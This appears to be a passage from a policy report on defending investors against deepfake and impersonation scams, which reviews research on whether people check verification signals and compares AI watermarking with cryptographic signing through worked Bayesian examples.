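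The most interesting before-and-after evidence comes from Taiwan, where a 2024 anti-fraud law requires large platforms to verify advertisers' identities and disclose who placed and paid for each advert. The government fined Meta in 2025 for incomplete disclosure. That December, Reuters reported from internal Meta documents that scam adverts shown in Taiwan fell steeply once verification began, but that adverts blocked there then reached users in other countries. Comparing only Taiwan's figures before and after verification would count those displaced adverts as a success. The figures are also Meta's own, and Meta can count only the scams it recognises.

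Platforms have a financial reason to extend advertiser checks slowly. Reuters reported that Meta had internally projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive.

Fraudsters can also avoid being classified as financial advertisers. The fake pictures of Andrew Bailey on X in June 2026 looked like news about a brawl, and the trading scheme appeared only in the linked article. Fraudsters can take over a verified advertiser's account, or show the platform's reviewers a harmless page and send everyone else to a different one. They can also reach people without adverts. The defendants in the YouTube case allegedly relied on comments, fake LinkedIn profiles and group chats, which advertiser checks would not cover.

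App stores can also check firms before investors encounter them. In November 2025, SEBI (2025) described a distinct app-store label for the genuine trading apps of registered firms. The label should help investors tell a broker's real app from a copy with "Pro" added to its name, but they won't see it if a fraudster sends them a download link in a chat that bypasses the store.

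## Whether people check verification signals

A human-read check protects a person only if five things go right:

- The signal is present. The firm signed the video, for example, or the platform kept the label.
- She notices it.
- She understands it, and doesn't take a padlock as proof that a broker is honest.
- She believes it over whatever the caller is telling her.
- She acts on it, by hanging up or keeping her money.

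If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, the check protects about a third of people (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 95% a step, it protects 77%. These figures treat the steps as independent, but someone who notices a signal is more likely than average to understand it. If only 5% of people notice a signal, it can't protect more than 5%, however well the other four steps go.

Few studies follow anyone through all five steps. Most test one or two, usually with an invented message and nothing at stake.

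### How often investors look anyone up

The best long-running figures on checking come from the FINRA Investor Education Foundation's survey of American investors, which asks whether they have ever checked a financial professional's background, registration or licence with a state or federal regulator. *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20% said yes in the 2024 survey. The figure was 24% in 2015, 23% in 2018 and 18% in 2021.

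In the 2024 survey, 2,861 adults with investments outside retirement accounts answered online. The sampling error on a figure of 20% is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the small rise since 2021 may be due to chance. The survey does show that checking has not become more common over nine years, even though regulators kept recommending it.

Asking investors whether they have ever checked a professional can't show how likely they are to check the next stranger who contacts them. Someone who looked up one broker in 2009 and nobody since counts as a yes. Suppose every investor has met ten professionals, and 20% have checked at least one. If all investors check each professional with the same probability, that probability is only 2.2%. If a fifth of investors check everybody and the rest check nobody, the average probability is 20%.

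The question also covers people who had nobody to check because they buy funds on a website and have never used an adviser. Among those who often trade through a professional or someone at the professional's firm, 45% had checked, compared with 25% of those who often trade on a website or app. More than half of the people with the most obvious reason to use a register had therefore never done so. Some of those who had checked will have stopped after finding a genuine record, which doesn't expose a clone.

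In the FCA's November 2026 survey, 38% of British under-35s said they would check whether a firm is authorised before investing, against 73% of over-65s, according to the release that Actuarial Post reprints. Both figures are much higher than the American 20%, but the countries and questions differ, and the British figures measure intentions, and it is easy to say that one would check.

Most investors also see little reason to be on guard. Lin and colleagues found that 89% did not believe anyone had targeted them with an investment fraud in the past year, and only 6% believed someone had. The researchers find this hard to reconcile with the number of fraudulent pitches online. Anyone who received such a pitch without recognising it as fraud would answer no.

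### Confidence in spotting a fake

People who think they can recognise a fake voice have less reason to call back to check. In the FCA survey, 62% of UK adults said they could identify an investment scam that used AI, and 49% thought they could tell whether a video or voice recording of a well-known person was AI-made or altered. Under-35s were the most confident, with 74% saying they could identify an AI investment scam.

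Experiments give little support for that confidence. In the most useful study for phone fraud, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) recorded 220 people, cloned each voice with the commercial service ElevenLabs, and recruited 604 listeners for two separate tests.

In one test, 304 people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different real people who sounded alike, the typical listener gave that answer only 11% of the time.

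In the other test, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Listeners' age made no significant difference, so the under-35s' confidence doesn't seem to come from being better at telling the two apart.

The FCA's 62% and this 61% are not comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of clips. It is more useful to compare judging a caller's voice with ringing the firm. Suppose a client again thinks there is a 10% chance that a caller is fake, and that she judges voices as accurately as these listeners. Her estimate should fall to about 6% if the voice sounds real to her and rise to about 17% if it sounds artificial. Neither estimate is a good basis for moving £20,000, whereas ringing the firm on a number she found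 herself could take the estimate down to about 0.1%.

Other studies put listeners in a similar range, with some wide exceptions:

| Where the result appears | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones of 220 speakers, 300 listeners | 61% of clones and 67% of real voices correct |
| *The Voiceprint Fallacy* | English and Mandarin speech, 529 listeners | 73% correct |
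| *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* | Many earlier studies | Mostly 60% to 80% correct |
| The same overview | A clone of a professor the listeners knew | 37% recognised it as a clone |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 16 scam-call clips, 22 listeners | 37.5% correct |

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) and *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) both summarise earlier experiments. The experiment with a professor's cloned voice is the most relevant to company fraud, because it suggests that knowing a voice may not protect the listener. People do better with politicians, and Barrington and colleagues cite a study in which viewers told real political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time. But voters hear a president every week and know what he is likely to say, while most clients hear their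 adviser a few times a year.

The lowest score comes from the study closest to an actual scam, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote four short scripts for bank, tax, lottery and prize scams, had two men record them, and generated matching versions with two stock AI voices. Listeners got 37.5% right, worse than chance, and were often moderately or highly confident in their mistakes. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "um"s into both versions. With only four voices, the low score may largely reflect two human readers who sounded stiff and two AI voices that sounded natural. The study is better evidence that those cues don't help listeners recognize AI voices than that people are reliably wrong.

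People also have trouble telling synthetic faces from real ones. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid in which participants did about as well as chance and rated the synthetic faces more trustworthy.

Training people to detect fake speech has had mixed results. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but didn't improve their answers. The overview of voice studies mentions another experiment in which training did help. Most of these experiments used older speech generators, so any benefit may not carry over to newer ones.

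Laboratory listeners also have an advantage over victims, because researchers have usually told them to look for fakes. Barrington's identity test, in which nobody mentioned AI, is closer to the situation of an accounts clerk answering the phone, and the clones were most convincing in that test. But listeners also had a disadvantage, because the clips averaged about five seconds and they couldn't ask the speaker questions. Longer clips made AI voices somewhat easier to identify.

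### Whether there is a signal to see

People who can't tell from the content whether a message is genuine need a verification signal, and often there isn't one. Only about half of the phone calls in TransNexus's August data arrived with a signature, and few financial firms sign their videos.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected 10,722 posts on subjects such as elections and public health, and experts examined 500 of them closely. Platforms had labelled 33% of the posts that the experts identified as deepfakes. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

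The researchers also uploaded material from ten popular AI tools with its standard marks intact. The platforms labelled 61% of these uploads and commonly stripped the marks afterwards. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier 2026 test by the publication *Indicator*, in which YouTube labelled roughly half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%.

The 61% is a best case because the researchers, unlike fraudsters, were not trying to hide anything. The 33% is closer to what viewers encounter, though the experts were not looking at scam adverts, and platforms may treat paid adverts differently from ordinary posts. On either figure, a viewer who waits for a label before becoming suspicious will miss many fakes.

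### Noticing what is missing

Banks were early to ask customers to check a verification signal on a large scale. From the mid-2000s, many had each customer choose a picture, such as a sailing boat, that appeared at every login. The operator of a fake site wouldn't know which picture to show, so a missing picture was supposed to warn the customer.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Stuart Schechter and colleagues tested whether 67 bank customers would notice missing security signals while doing ordinary online banking tasks. They first removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, and nobody withheld a password. They then removed the picture each customer had chosen to help them recognize the bank's site, and 23 of the 25 people using their real accounts still entered their passwords. Finally, they replaced the login page with a full-page warning, and about a third of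 those using their own accounts continued.

Joel Lee, Lujo Bauer and Michelle Mazurek repeated the picture test online in 2015 with 482 people. When the picture and its caption disappeared, 73% entered their passwords. Changing how the picture looked generally made little difference.

These studies are old, and many banks have since dropped the pictures, but the design they tested is still in use. India's green triangle protects investors only if they notice when it is missing, and the same would be true of a rule that genuine announcements carry a signature. The 73% and the 23 out of 25 are the best available guide to how well relying on people to notice a missing signal works when they are busy with something else.

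People can also miss signals that are displayed. For *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 sighted and 13 blind or partially sighted people as they browsed AI-made clips on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups frequently overlooked the platforms' AI labels and relied more on titles, descriptions and comments. The sample is too small to estimate how often people miss labels. But the finding is a concern for investors, because the uploader writes the title and, in the SEC's YouTube case, the alleged fraudsters wrote the comments.

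### Understanding what a signal means

For years, banks and consumer groups told people to look for the padlock in the browser. People learned to trust it without learning what it meant. The padlock shows that the connection to a website is encrypted, not who runs the website. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants correctly understood this, and by then most fake websites had a padlock too.

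Browsers also tried displaying a company's legal name beside its web address, usually in green, if the company had passed stricter identity checks. In 2017 a security researcher, Ian Carroll, showed one weakness of this by legally registering a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtaining a certificate for it. Browsers then displayed the same name for his site as for the well-known payments firm. A clone firm could have done the same for a few hundred dollars, without forging anything.

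The larger weakness was that the name hardly affected what people did. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Christopher Thompson and colleagues at Google hid the company name from some Chrome users and compared their behaviour with that of users who could still see it. Most of what they measured didn't change. The result is hard to dismiss because the experiment covered people's ordinary browsing and was far larger than any laboratory study.

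Google acted on the result. In September 2019 Chrome moved the company name out of the address bar into a panel that users have to open, and Firefox did much the same the next month. In 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon. It had already been marking unencrypted sites "Not secure" since 2018. Once nearly all honest sites were encrypted, it made more sense to warn users about unencrypted sites than to highlight encrypted ones. Genuine financial messages are not signed nearly that widely.

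In 2019 Tavish Vaidya and colleagues published two online experiments, with 748 and 2,041 participants, on whether Twitter's blue tick made people believe a post. For unfamiliar accounts, the tick made no significant difference to whether people would share the post or act on it. The researchers welcomed this as a sign that people didn't confuse a verified account with a true statement, but it could equally mean that many ignored the tick.

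Twitter changed what the blue tick meant when it began selling it. Madelyne Xiao and colleagues then surveyed 299 Americans for a study published in 2023. More than half misunderstood what an account had to do to get a blue tick, and over 80% misunderstood the new gold and grey ones. An investor who learned the rules in 2021 and still relied on them in 2023 would have misread the tick through no fault of her own.

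Content Credentials seem likely to run into the same problem. Young and colleagues' first finding is general confusion about the purpose and limits of these tools, and Golaszewski and colleagues attribute some of it to promotional material that has overstated what C2PA delivers. Evidence from users, mainly from one experiment, suggests the same.

### Whether Content Credentials change what people believe

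Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, built a mock Twitter feed and collected usable data from 595 people, about half in the United States and half in Britain. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each of nine images and videos and how much they believed a claim about it. They did this twice, first with a normal-looking feed and then with a small icon on each item that opened a panel showing who had made and edited it.

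About half the participants saw only complete records. The other half saw a mixture of items with valid, incomplete and invalid records. The table gives the average change in their ratings between the rounds. "Honest" items really showed what the claim described.

| Record shown | Honest items: trust | Honest items: belief in the claim | Misleading items: trust | Misleading items: belief in the claim |
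|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

Valid records helped a little in both directions. They helped more with spliced pictures, lowering belief in the false claim by 0.8 to 0.9 of a point, because the panel showed the splice.

The lower left shows that when a genuine item had a broken record, trust in it fell by more than a point on a scale that spans four points. In the study, "invalid" meant that someone had tampered with the record, but the picture itself was fine. Participants treated a problem with the record as a problem with the picture. One wrote that they "wasn't sure if invalid meant it failed a check" or something else.

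This matters for the brokerage whose chief executive denies that withdrawals are frozen. If a platform re-encodes the video but leaves the old manifest attached, the check fails, and clients would probably trust the real denial less than if the firm had never signed it. That risk is a good reason to follow Young and colleagues' advice to show the public only high-confidence results.

Everyone saw the plain feed first, so some of the change may come from rating the same pictures again. That can't explain the effect of invalid records, because the researchers also compared people who saw the same item with a valid or an invalid record. For one honest news article, an invalid record lowered trust by 1.13 points compared with a valid one. A more serious limit is that the study barely tests whether people notice the icon. Participants got a pictorial overview of it before the second round, and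 the screen scrolled to each post and highlighted it. A couple of them said they wouldn't have spotted the icon without the overview.

Also, no one in the study used a valid record to lie. A fraudster who signs a deepfake with a stolen certificate would benefit from the effect shown in the top row of the table.

### What AI labels do to everything else

A label that says "made with AI" could make people believe fakes that have no label, or doubt honest material that has one.

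In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) first ran five focus groups with 18 people, who generally thought labels would help them avoid deception. They then ran a survey experiment in which 1,354 people judged news posts that made true or false claims and had either AI-generated or human-made images.

Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images, as lawmakers hope they will. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with labelled AI images. Participants seem to have used the label to judge whether claims were true, when it only describes how the image was made.

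The first side effect matters most for scams. If a fraudster pairs a real photograph of a fund manager with an invented quotation, his advert has no AI image to label, and it may look more genuine beside adverts that do have labels. Earlier research on fact-check warnings found the same pattern, which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labelling works.

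Labelling some items can also increase belief in misleading AI-made items that have no label, according to recent experiments cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues. They themselves found that platforms missed two thirds of deepfakes, so partial labelling could do real harm, though how much is unclear. The effects in this literature tend to be modest, and nobody appears to have measured them with investment adverts.

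People also follow a label when it is wrong. In the face experiment in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), participants couldn't reliably detect synthetic faces from the faces alone, and their responses tracked the label the researchers attached even when it contradicted the face. The "reversal" attack on the brokerage's genuine denial could therefore work on many viewers.

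Disclosure can also hurt honest users of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. The adviser who labels her dubbed Polish market update may therefore lose a little credibility with her clients, while a competitor who doesn't disclose using AI avoids that loss.

More detail might soften this. LeeYouk's own system lets creators record which part of a picture AI changed and why. In a test with 15 creators and 15 viewers, the viewers used these records to assess posts and became more aware of partial edits. They approved of the disclosure but didn't consistently trust what the pictures showed as a result, which is arguably the right response. The test is a weak guide to how people treat adverts they scroll past, because it had only 15 viewers, who had agreed to examine nine posts.

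These experiments also used images on a screen, which differ greatly from a call about one's savings. The volunteers had nothing to lose and no relationship with whoever posted the image, and no one argued with them. A fraud victim may have talked to her "adviser" every day for two months. When a warning appears, he can explain it away, and believing it would mean giving up the profit she sees on her screen. The laboratory results for noticing and understanding may carry over reasonably well, but those for believing are probably too optimistic.

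Experiments can also understate how careful people are. Schechter and colleagues asked some participants to play a role using invented accounts, and those participants were significantly less careful than the ones who logged in with their own. People do take more care with real money, provided they realise it is at risk.

### Acting on a warning

Many people don't treat even obvious warning signs as a reason to stop. The FINRA Foundation asked the 2,861 investors in its survey whether they would put money into an opportunity that promised a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year for five years. Only a fraudster makes that promise, but half said yes, as did 36% of those with high investing knowledge. Some respondents may have assumed the guarantee was real, so these figures probably overstate how many would pay a stranger.

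In FCA research, only 36% of people who own or are considering investments said that a "last chance to buy" offer would make them more cautious, according to Professional Adviser's *Brits better at spotting horror movie warning signs than investment red flags* (2026).

People can know they should check a source and still not do it. The FCA also surveyed 18- to 40-year-olds who invest or are thinking about it. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 86% understood the need to check the sources an AI tool refers to, and 38% were happy to make an investment decision based solely on what the tool produced. Those figures add up to 124%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 24% were in both groups.

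Victims may have little time to reconsider. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI deepfakes are now convincing enough to trick people easily* that more than half of UK victims paid within 30 minutes, a figure that covers several kinds of scam, including fake delivery alerts. A ten-minute check would have to begin almost immediately to help them. An investor in a group chat has weeks to check, but no clear prompt to start.

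The evidence on phone warnings is better because researchers have measured what people do. In a paper presented in 2020, Imani Sherman and colleagues tested the warnings that anti-robocall apps show on an incoming call. The strongest designs reduced the likelihood that people would answer by as much as 43%, but the benefit disappeared when the attacker used a little information about the target, such as a phone number they would recognise. A year earlier, Huahong Tu and colleagues had placed scam calls to 3,000 people at a university who didn't know about the study. A spoofed caller ID significantly increased the number who gave away part of their Social Security number.

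According to Bhatti and colleagues, Tu's team also found that people often went along with scam calls despite expressing suspicion. The employee at Arup did the same.

### Defaults and blocks

People act on a warning far more often when it interrupts them. In a 2008 study, Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 participants, and 97% fell for at least one. When the browser blocked the page and made them choose what to do, 79% heeded the warning, but only one person heeded a passive warning that could be ignored.

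Figures from ordinary use are similar. In a 2013 paper, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Firefox users clicked through only 9% of phishing warnings, and Chrome users 18%. For warnings about faulty certificates, which honest websites often triggered, the figures were 33% and 70%. People had evidently learned which warnings tended to be wrong, although the two browsers' designs also differed.

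An interrupting warning can work even when people don't understand the risk. In 2015 Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to help people understand the risk, but concluded that they had failed to do so. However, the new page made the safe choice a bright button and hid the unsafe one, and nearly 30% more of all users who saw it stayed safe.

Prompts at the right moment work for investors too. American brokerage firms ask customers to name a "trusted contact", someone the firm can call if it suspects that a customer is being exploited. Lin and colleagues found that 42% of investors had named one, and that 65% of those had done so while opening a new account. Of those without a contact, 81% didn't recall being asked for one, and about half were willing to name one. By contrast, only 11% of investors said they read firms' disclosure documents in full, down from 19% in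 2015. These documents include Form CRS, which has the phone number that would expose a clone.

Blocking an installation outright removes the user's choice. In 2024 Google began a pilot in Singapore in which Android refused to install certain apps from outside its store if they asked for permissions that fraudsters often abuse. Google says it blocked nearly 900,000 installations on about 200,000 phones in six months. That figure counts blocked installations, not prevented frauds, and some of the apps were presumably harmless. It averages more than four blocked attempts per phone. Some people kept trying, and at least some of them probably had a caller telling them to.

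The main weakness of any protection that customers can switch off is that scammers can coach them into doing so. Google has responded by blocking changes to certain settings during calls with unknown contacts, which suggests that such coaching happens.

Banks often deal with customers whom fraudsters have coached. In 2018 a fraudster who claimed to work with the FCA persuaded a British couple, the Philipps, to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, supposedly to keep it safe. Barclays rang Mrs Philipp to confirm the instructions, and she did. The couple also rebuffed the police. The call verified that the customer was genuine but did not expose the fraudster directing her. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's clear instructions.

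Singapore has gone further than most countries in stopping payments that customers want to make. The government says victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of the scams reported there in the first nine months of 2024. Under a law that took effect in July 2025, the police can order banks to temporarily restrict a person's payments if they reasonably believe she is about to send money to a scammer. The police are supposed to do this only as a last resort, after other attempts to convince her have failed.

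## Marking and signing compared on the same scams

An investor who checks every video she receives may still learn very little from the checks. By Bayes' rule, how much she learns depends on the share of scams that carry the sign she is looking for, the share of genuine videos that carry it, and how common scams are among the videos she receives.

In this invented example, investors receive 1,000 videos they didn't ask for. Each shows a named financial professional recommending an investment. Fraudsters made 300 of the videos and genuine firms made the other 700, so before any check the chance that a given video is a scam is 30%. After a check, Bayes' rule gives:

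chance of a scam = scams with that result ÷ all videos with that result

### What an investor learns from each check

If 10% of the scams and 2% of the genuine videos carry a mark that her phone can read, then 30 scams and 14 genuine videos are marked. A marked video therefore has a 30/44 chance of being a scam, or about 68%. For a video without a readable mark, the chance is 270/956, or about 28%. A mark is a good reason for suspicion, but 956 of the 1,000 videos have none that she can read, and the lack of one lowers her estimate by less than two points.

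The 68% also depends on honest firms seldom using AI. If 10% of genuine videos carried a mark too, finding one would leave the chance of a scam unchanged at 30%. If 20% did, a mark would lower the chance to about 18%. Young and colleagues expect synthetic media eventually to overtake authentic media, which would push the 68% down.

For signing, count a signature only if it names the professional's firm and leads back to an issuer on the trust list. Suppose 0.1% of scams pass that test, perhaps with a stolen key. The chance of a scam then depends on how many genuine firms sign:

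| Genuine videos with a valid signature | Chance of a scam if the signature is missing | Chance of a scam if it is present |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 46% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 68% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 90% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 98% | under 0.1% |

A missing signature is weak evidence of a scam until nearly all honest senders sign. If a video has a 30% chance of being a scam, the odds are 3 to 7. Finding no signature multiplies those odds by the share of scams without one (99.9%) divided by the share of genuine videos without one. The multiplier is about 1.05 if 95% of genuine videos lack a signature and about 20 if 5% do. Moving from 5% to 50% adoption only roughly halves the unsigned share of genuine videos, while moving from 50% to 95% cuts it tenfold. In this example, adoption must reach 80% before a missing signature is as strong evidence of a scam as a mark.

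A valid signature is useful at much lower adoption than a missing one. Even at 5% adoption, it lowers the chance that a video is a scam from 30% to under 1%, so a firm that signs early can reassure clients who check. Criminals would have more reason to steal keys as people came to rely on signatures. But if 5% of scams carried a valid signature at 95% adoption, the chance that a signed video was a scam would still be only about 2%.

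A missing mark could in principle become just as informative. If 95% of scams carried a readable mark, only about 2% of unmarked videos would be scams. But that would require fraudsters to leave the marks on their own scams, whereas near-universal signing requires only honest firms to act.

An investor who finds neither a mark nor a signature on a video has learned almost nothing about whether it is a scam. At 5% adoption, about 921 of the 1,000 videos would have neither, and 29% of those would be scams. This calculation assumes the two results are independent, but Jia and colleagues warn that signals that look independent may fail together, for example when someone regenerates the file with another model.

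When scams are rare, a signal can flag more genuine adverts than scams. If only one advert in 100 on a platform is a scam, a mark raises the chance that an advert is a scam to about 5%, and a missing signature at 95% adoption raises it to about 17%. Either could justify a closer look by the platform's staff, but neither is nearly enough to justify an accusation.

### When people or devices act on the result

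Suppose 1,000 scam contacts arrive without a valid signature. If 20% of recipients look for one, and 80% of those act on finding none, the check stops 160 scams. If devices covering 60% of recipients block these contacts automatically, they stop 600. These rates are invented too. The 20% is probably too high, since it matches the share of American investors who said they had ever looked up a professional.

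Refusing unsigned contacts also turns away honest people. If scams still make up 30% of contacts, the 1,000 scams arrive alongside about 2,333 genuine messages, and the losses among those depend on how many firms sign:

| Genuine messages with a valid signature | Genuine messages without one | Rejected by people who look and act | Rejected by devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,217 | 355 | 1,330 |
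| 50% | 1,167 | 187 | 700 |
| 95% | 117 | 19 | 70 |
| 99% | 23 | 4 | 14 |

At 5% adoption the devices would reject 1,330 genuine messages to stop 600 scams, and customers would soon demand a way to switch the rule off. At 95% adoption they would reject 70. Devices stop nearly four times as many scams as people do, but they also reject nearly four times as many genuine messages. Only wider signing improves the ratio of scams stopped to genuine messages rejected. People could do a little better than the figures in the table, because someone who was expecting her adviser's message might ring him before deleting it.

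The ratio gets much worse where scams are rare. If one message in 100 is a scam, 1,000 scams arrive with 99,000 genuine messages. Even at 95% adoption, the devices would reject 2,970 genuine messages to stop the same 600 scams.

The 600 would also shrink as fraudsters adapted, since they could concentrate on the 40% of people whose devices don't enforce the rule. They could also attack the check itself through denial of service, which Young and colleagues list as a threat. The attacker overloads a checking service until it stops responding, perhaps just before a time-sensitive campaign. A device that can't complete its check has to let everything through or refuse everything, and a fraudster promoting a fund "closing at five" could profit if it lets everything through.

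### Three cases and four measures

The same comparison looks different on three real fraud cases: the Ostin share scheme, the alleged impersonation of chief executives in the November 2026 indictment, and the AI-made pictures of Andrew Bailey that advertised a trading scheme on X. This is partly because marks and signatures are only two of the available measures. Others include channel checks, such as calling back on an independently found number and vetting whoever places an advert, and payment checks, such as payee-name matching, second approval and waiting periods.

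| Measure | Ostin share scheme | November 2026 indictment | Bailey adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | On the alleged deepfake adverts only, if the generator marked them and the platform showed the mark | Only if a mark in the cloned voice survived the call and the company's phone system tested for it | Yes, if the generator marked the pictures and X checked for the mark and acted on it |
| Signing | Only if the real advisers' firms signed everything and investors knew to expect it | Yes, if the payment software refused any order without the executive's signature | Only if broadcasters signed their footage and viewers noticed when a signature was missing |
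| Channel checks | Yes, if the investor rang the adviser's firm on its registered number | Yes, if the employee rang the real executive or the real law firm | Yes, if X vetted the advertiser and looked at the page behind the link |
| Payment checks | No, because victims bought real shares through real brokers | Yes, if a second approver stayed off the calls and nobody could waive the rule | Only if the victim paid by bank transfer and the payee's name looked wrong to her |

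In the scam described in the indictment, signing would work on the payment order but not on the call. A payment order is a small piece of data, which a company's software can easily sign and check. The chief executive would approve the account number and amount with a key on his own phone, and the software would refuse the transfer without that approval. A company can also reach full adoption by itself by requiring a signature on every large payment it makes.

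The rule can delay a genuine payment, for example if the chief executive loses his phone on the day of a real takeover. And if it covers only payments above $5 million, a fraudster can ask for $4.9 million.

The Bailey pictures show a gap in signing that would remain even if more banks adopted it. They imitated television footage, so they didn't appear to come from Bailey or the Bank of England. Even a viewer who knew that the Bank signed everything it published would have had no reason to expect its signature on a broadcaster's pictures. Signing works well for messages that appear to come from a professional, but poorly for pictures of a professional that appear to come from someone else. Marking doesn't have this limit, because a mark relates to how a picture was made, regardless of who appears to have published it.

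Neither method would have helped much against the Ostin group chats. The photographs and credentials belonged to real advisers, so there may have been nothing synthetic to mark. A missing signature would have been a warning only to investors who knew that the adviser's firm signed its messages.

The authorities have had some success seizing the proceeds of such schemes. In June 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan sought forfeiture of more than $19.5 million in cash and stock that they had already seized, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million For Victims* (2026). The assets came from alleged pump-and-dumps in two Hong Kong-based companies listed on Nasdaq, CTRL Group and Dreamland. Seizure can return money to victims, but it doesn't prevent the initial loss.

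### The best argument for each

With marking, a fairly small number of AI companies do the work, and honest speakers don't have to do anything. An adviser who records a voice message on an old phone can carry on as before, and nobody has reason to trust her message less because she did nothing to it. The AI companies can spread the cost over millions of users, and they profit from the tools that create the problem. Marking can also help long before adoption is complete. In the example, only a tenth of the scams carried a mark, but each mark was still strong evidence.

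In 2025 India's government proposed that a label or identifier should cover 10% of the surface or duration of synthetic content, and that large platforms should ask users to declare synthetic uploads, according to Young and colleagues. Both rules would extend the burden of marking to honest people's everyday use of AI, while a fraudster would make a false declaration.

Signing doesn't rely on the fraudster. Removing a mark makes his fake look like most genuine videos, but removing a signature doesn't help him once clients expect one. Better AI models don't help him either, because a signature depends on a private key, not on how convincing the video looks. Honest firms have a reason to sign, since impersonation loses them clients and damages their reputation. Young and colleagues, whose employer makes AI tools, conclude that "certifying reality itself" must be a priority as AI-generated content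 grows.

Signing works better than marking for anything a firm issues itself, such as announcements, account details and payment orders, because the firm can sign every time and tell its clients that it does. Marking, despite its gaps, is more useful for adverts that show a well-known person, because a platform can look for marks without knowing who should have signed. It is harder to settle whether signing should extend from single firms to everyone who talks about money.

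### Cost to small firms

A large bank can afford to sign everything. In a hypothetical comparison, a bank with 12 million customers that spent £1 million a year on signing would pay about 8p per customer, while an adviser with 80 clients would pay £25 per client if she spent £2,000 a year on certificates, secure storage and somebody's time. She would also have to renew certificates and keep old files verifiable, and she would have no security team to notice a stolen key.

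A sole adviser's signature might also count for less. If checking tools show how secure the signing device is, an adviser signing on an ordinary laptop could rank below a bank signing on protected servers, even if she were more honest than the bank.

Small firms rarely build their own security systems. The company that holds an adviser's clients' investments could sign her messages, or her regulator could issue a key with her registration. That would lower the cost and probably protect the key better than she could. But if a thief stole the key of a signing service shared by 5,000 advisers, revoking it could cast doubt on all of their messages at once.

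Lawmakers would be wrong to make compliance cheaper by accepting simpler records. Young and colleagues warn that requiring platforms to show any data that follows a widely adopted standard may lead them to display ordinary photo metadata, which anyone, including a fraudster, can edit.

### Privacy

A signed recording can reveal who made it, when, where and on what device. A rule requiring everyone to sign recordings would therefore make someone who wants to report misconduct at her own brokerage choose between her safety and being believed.

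Revealing identity matters much less for a person selling investments, whose name, employer and branch address are usually on a public register already. A signing rule could apply only to people who ask the public for money, and the signature could name the firm but not the employee. Young and colleagues urge policymakers to treat privacy as critical, while recognising the value of identity when someone deliberately includes it.

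Location is harder, because people want to remove it after recording, but leaving it unsigned to allow this also lets an attacker change it. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest using additional signatures instead. One way would be to sign the location separately from the picture, so that deleting it left the rest verifiable and altering it broke a signature.

In private chats, signatures also create a privacy problem. Anyone can check a signature, so a thief who stole a client's messages could prove that she wrote them. Two phones can avoid this by authenticating each message with a code made from a secret key they share. The recipient can tell that the other phone sent the message, but either phone could have produced the code, so neither person can prove to an outsider who sent it. This would suit the client, but a regulator might want lasting proof of what her adviser recommended.

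### Honest people who do not sign

As more genuine senders sign their videos, honest people whose videos are unsigned look more suspicious. At 95% adoption in the example, 35 genuine videos in 1,000 lack a signature, and a careful investor should consider each of them 90% likely to be a scam. Those videos would probably come disproportionately from sole advisers, people with old equipment, and firms in countries with no recognised issuer.

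Young and colleagues recommend public education and research on how tools display results, so that people don't dismiss authentic media that lacks a record. Education can't do much about the 90%, because that figure is correct given the assumptions. The investor needs something else to check. If she calls the firm on its registered number and it confirms the video, the chance of a scam falls from 90% to about 8%, assuming that the firm wrongly confirms 1% of fakes. An unsigned message should therefore lead to a delay and a phone call, not an automatic refusal. Jia and colleagues state the general principle that the strength of the evidence should match the consequence of acting on it.

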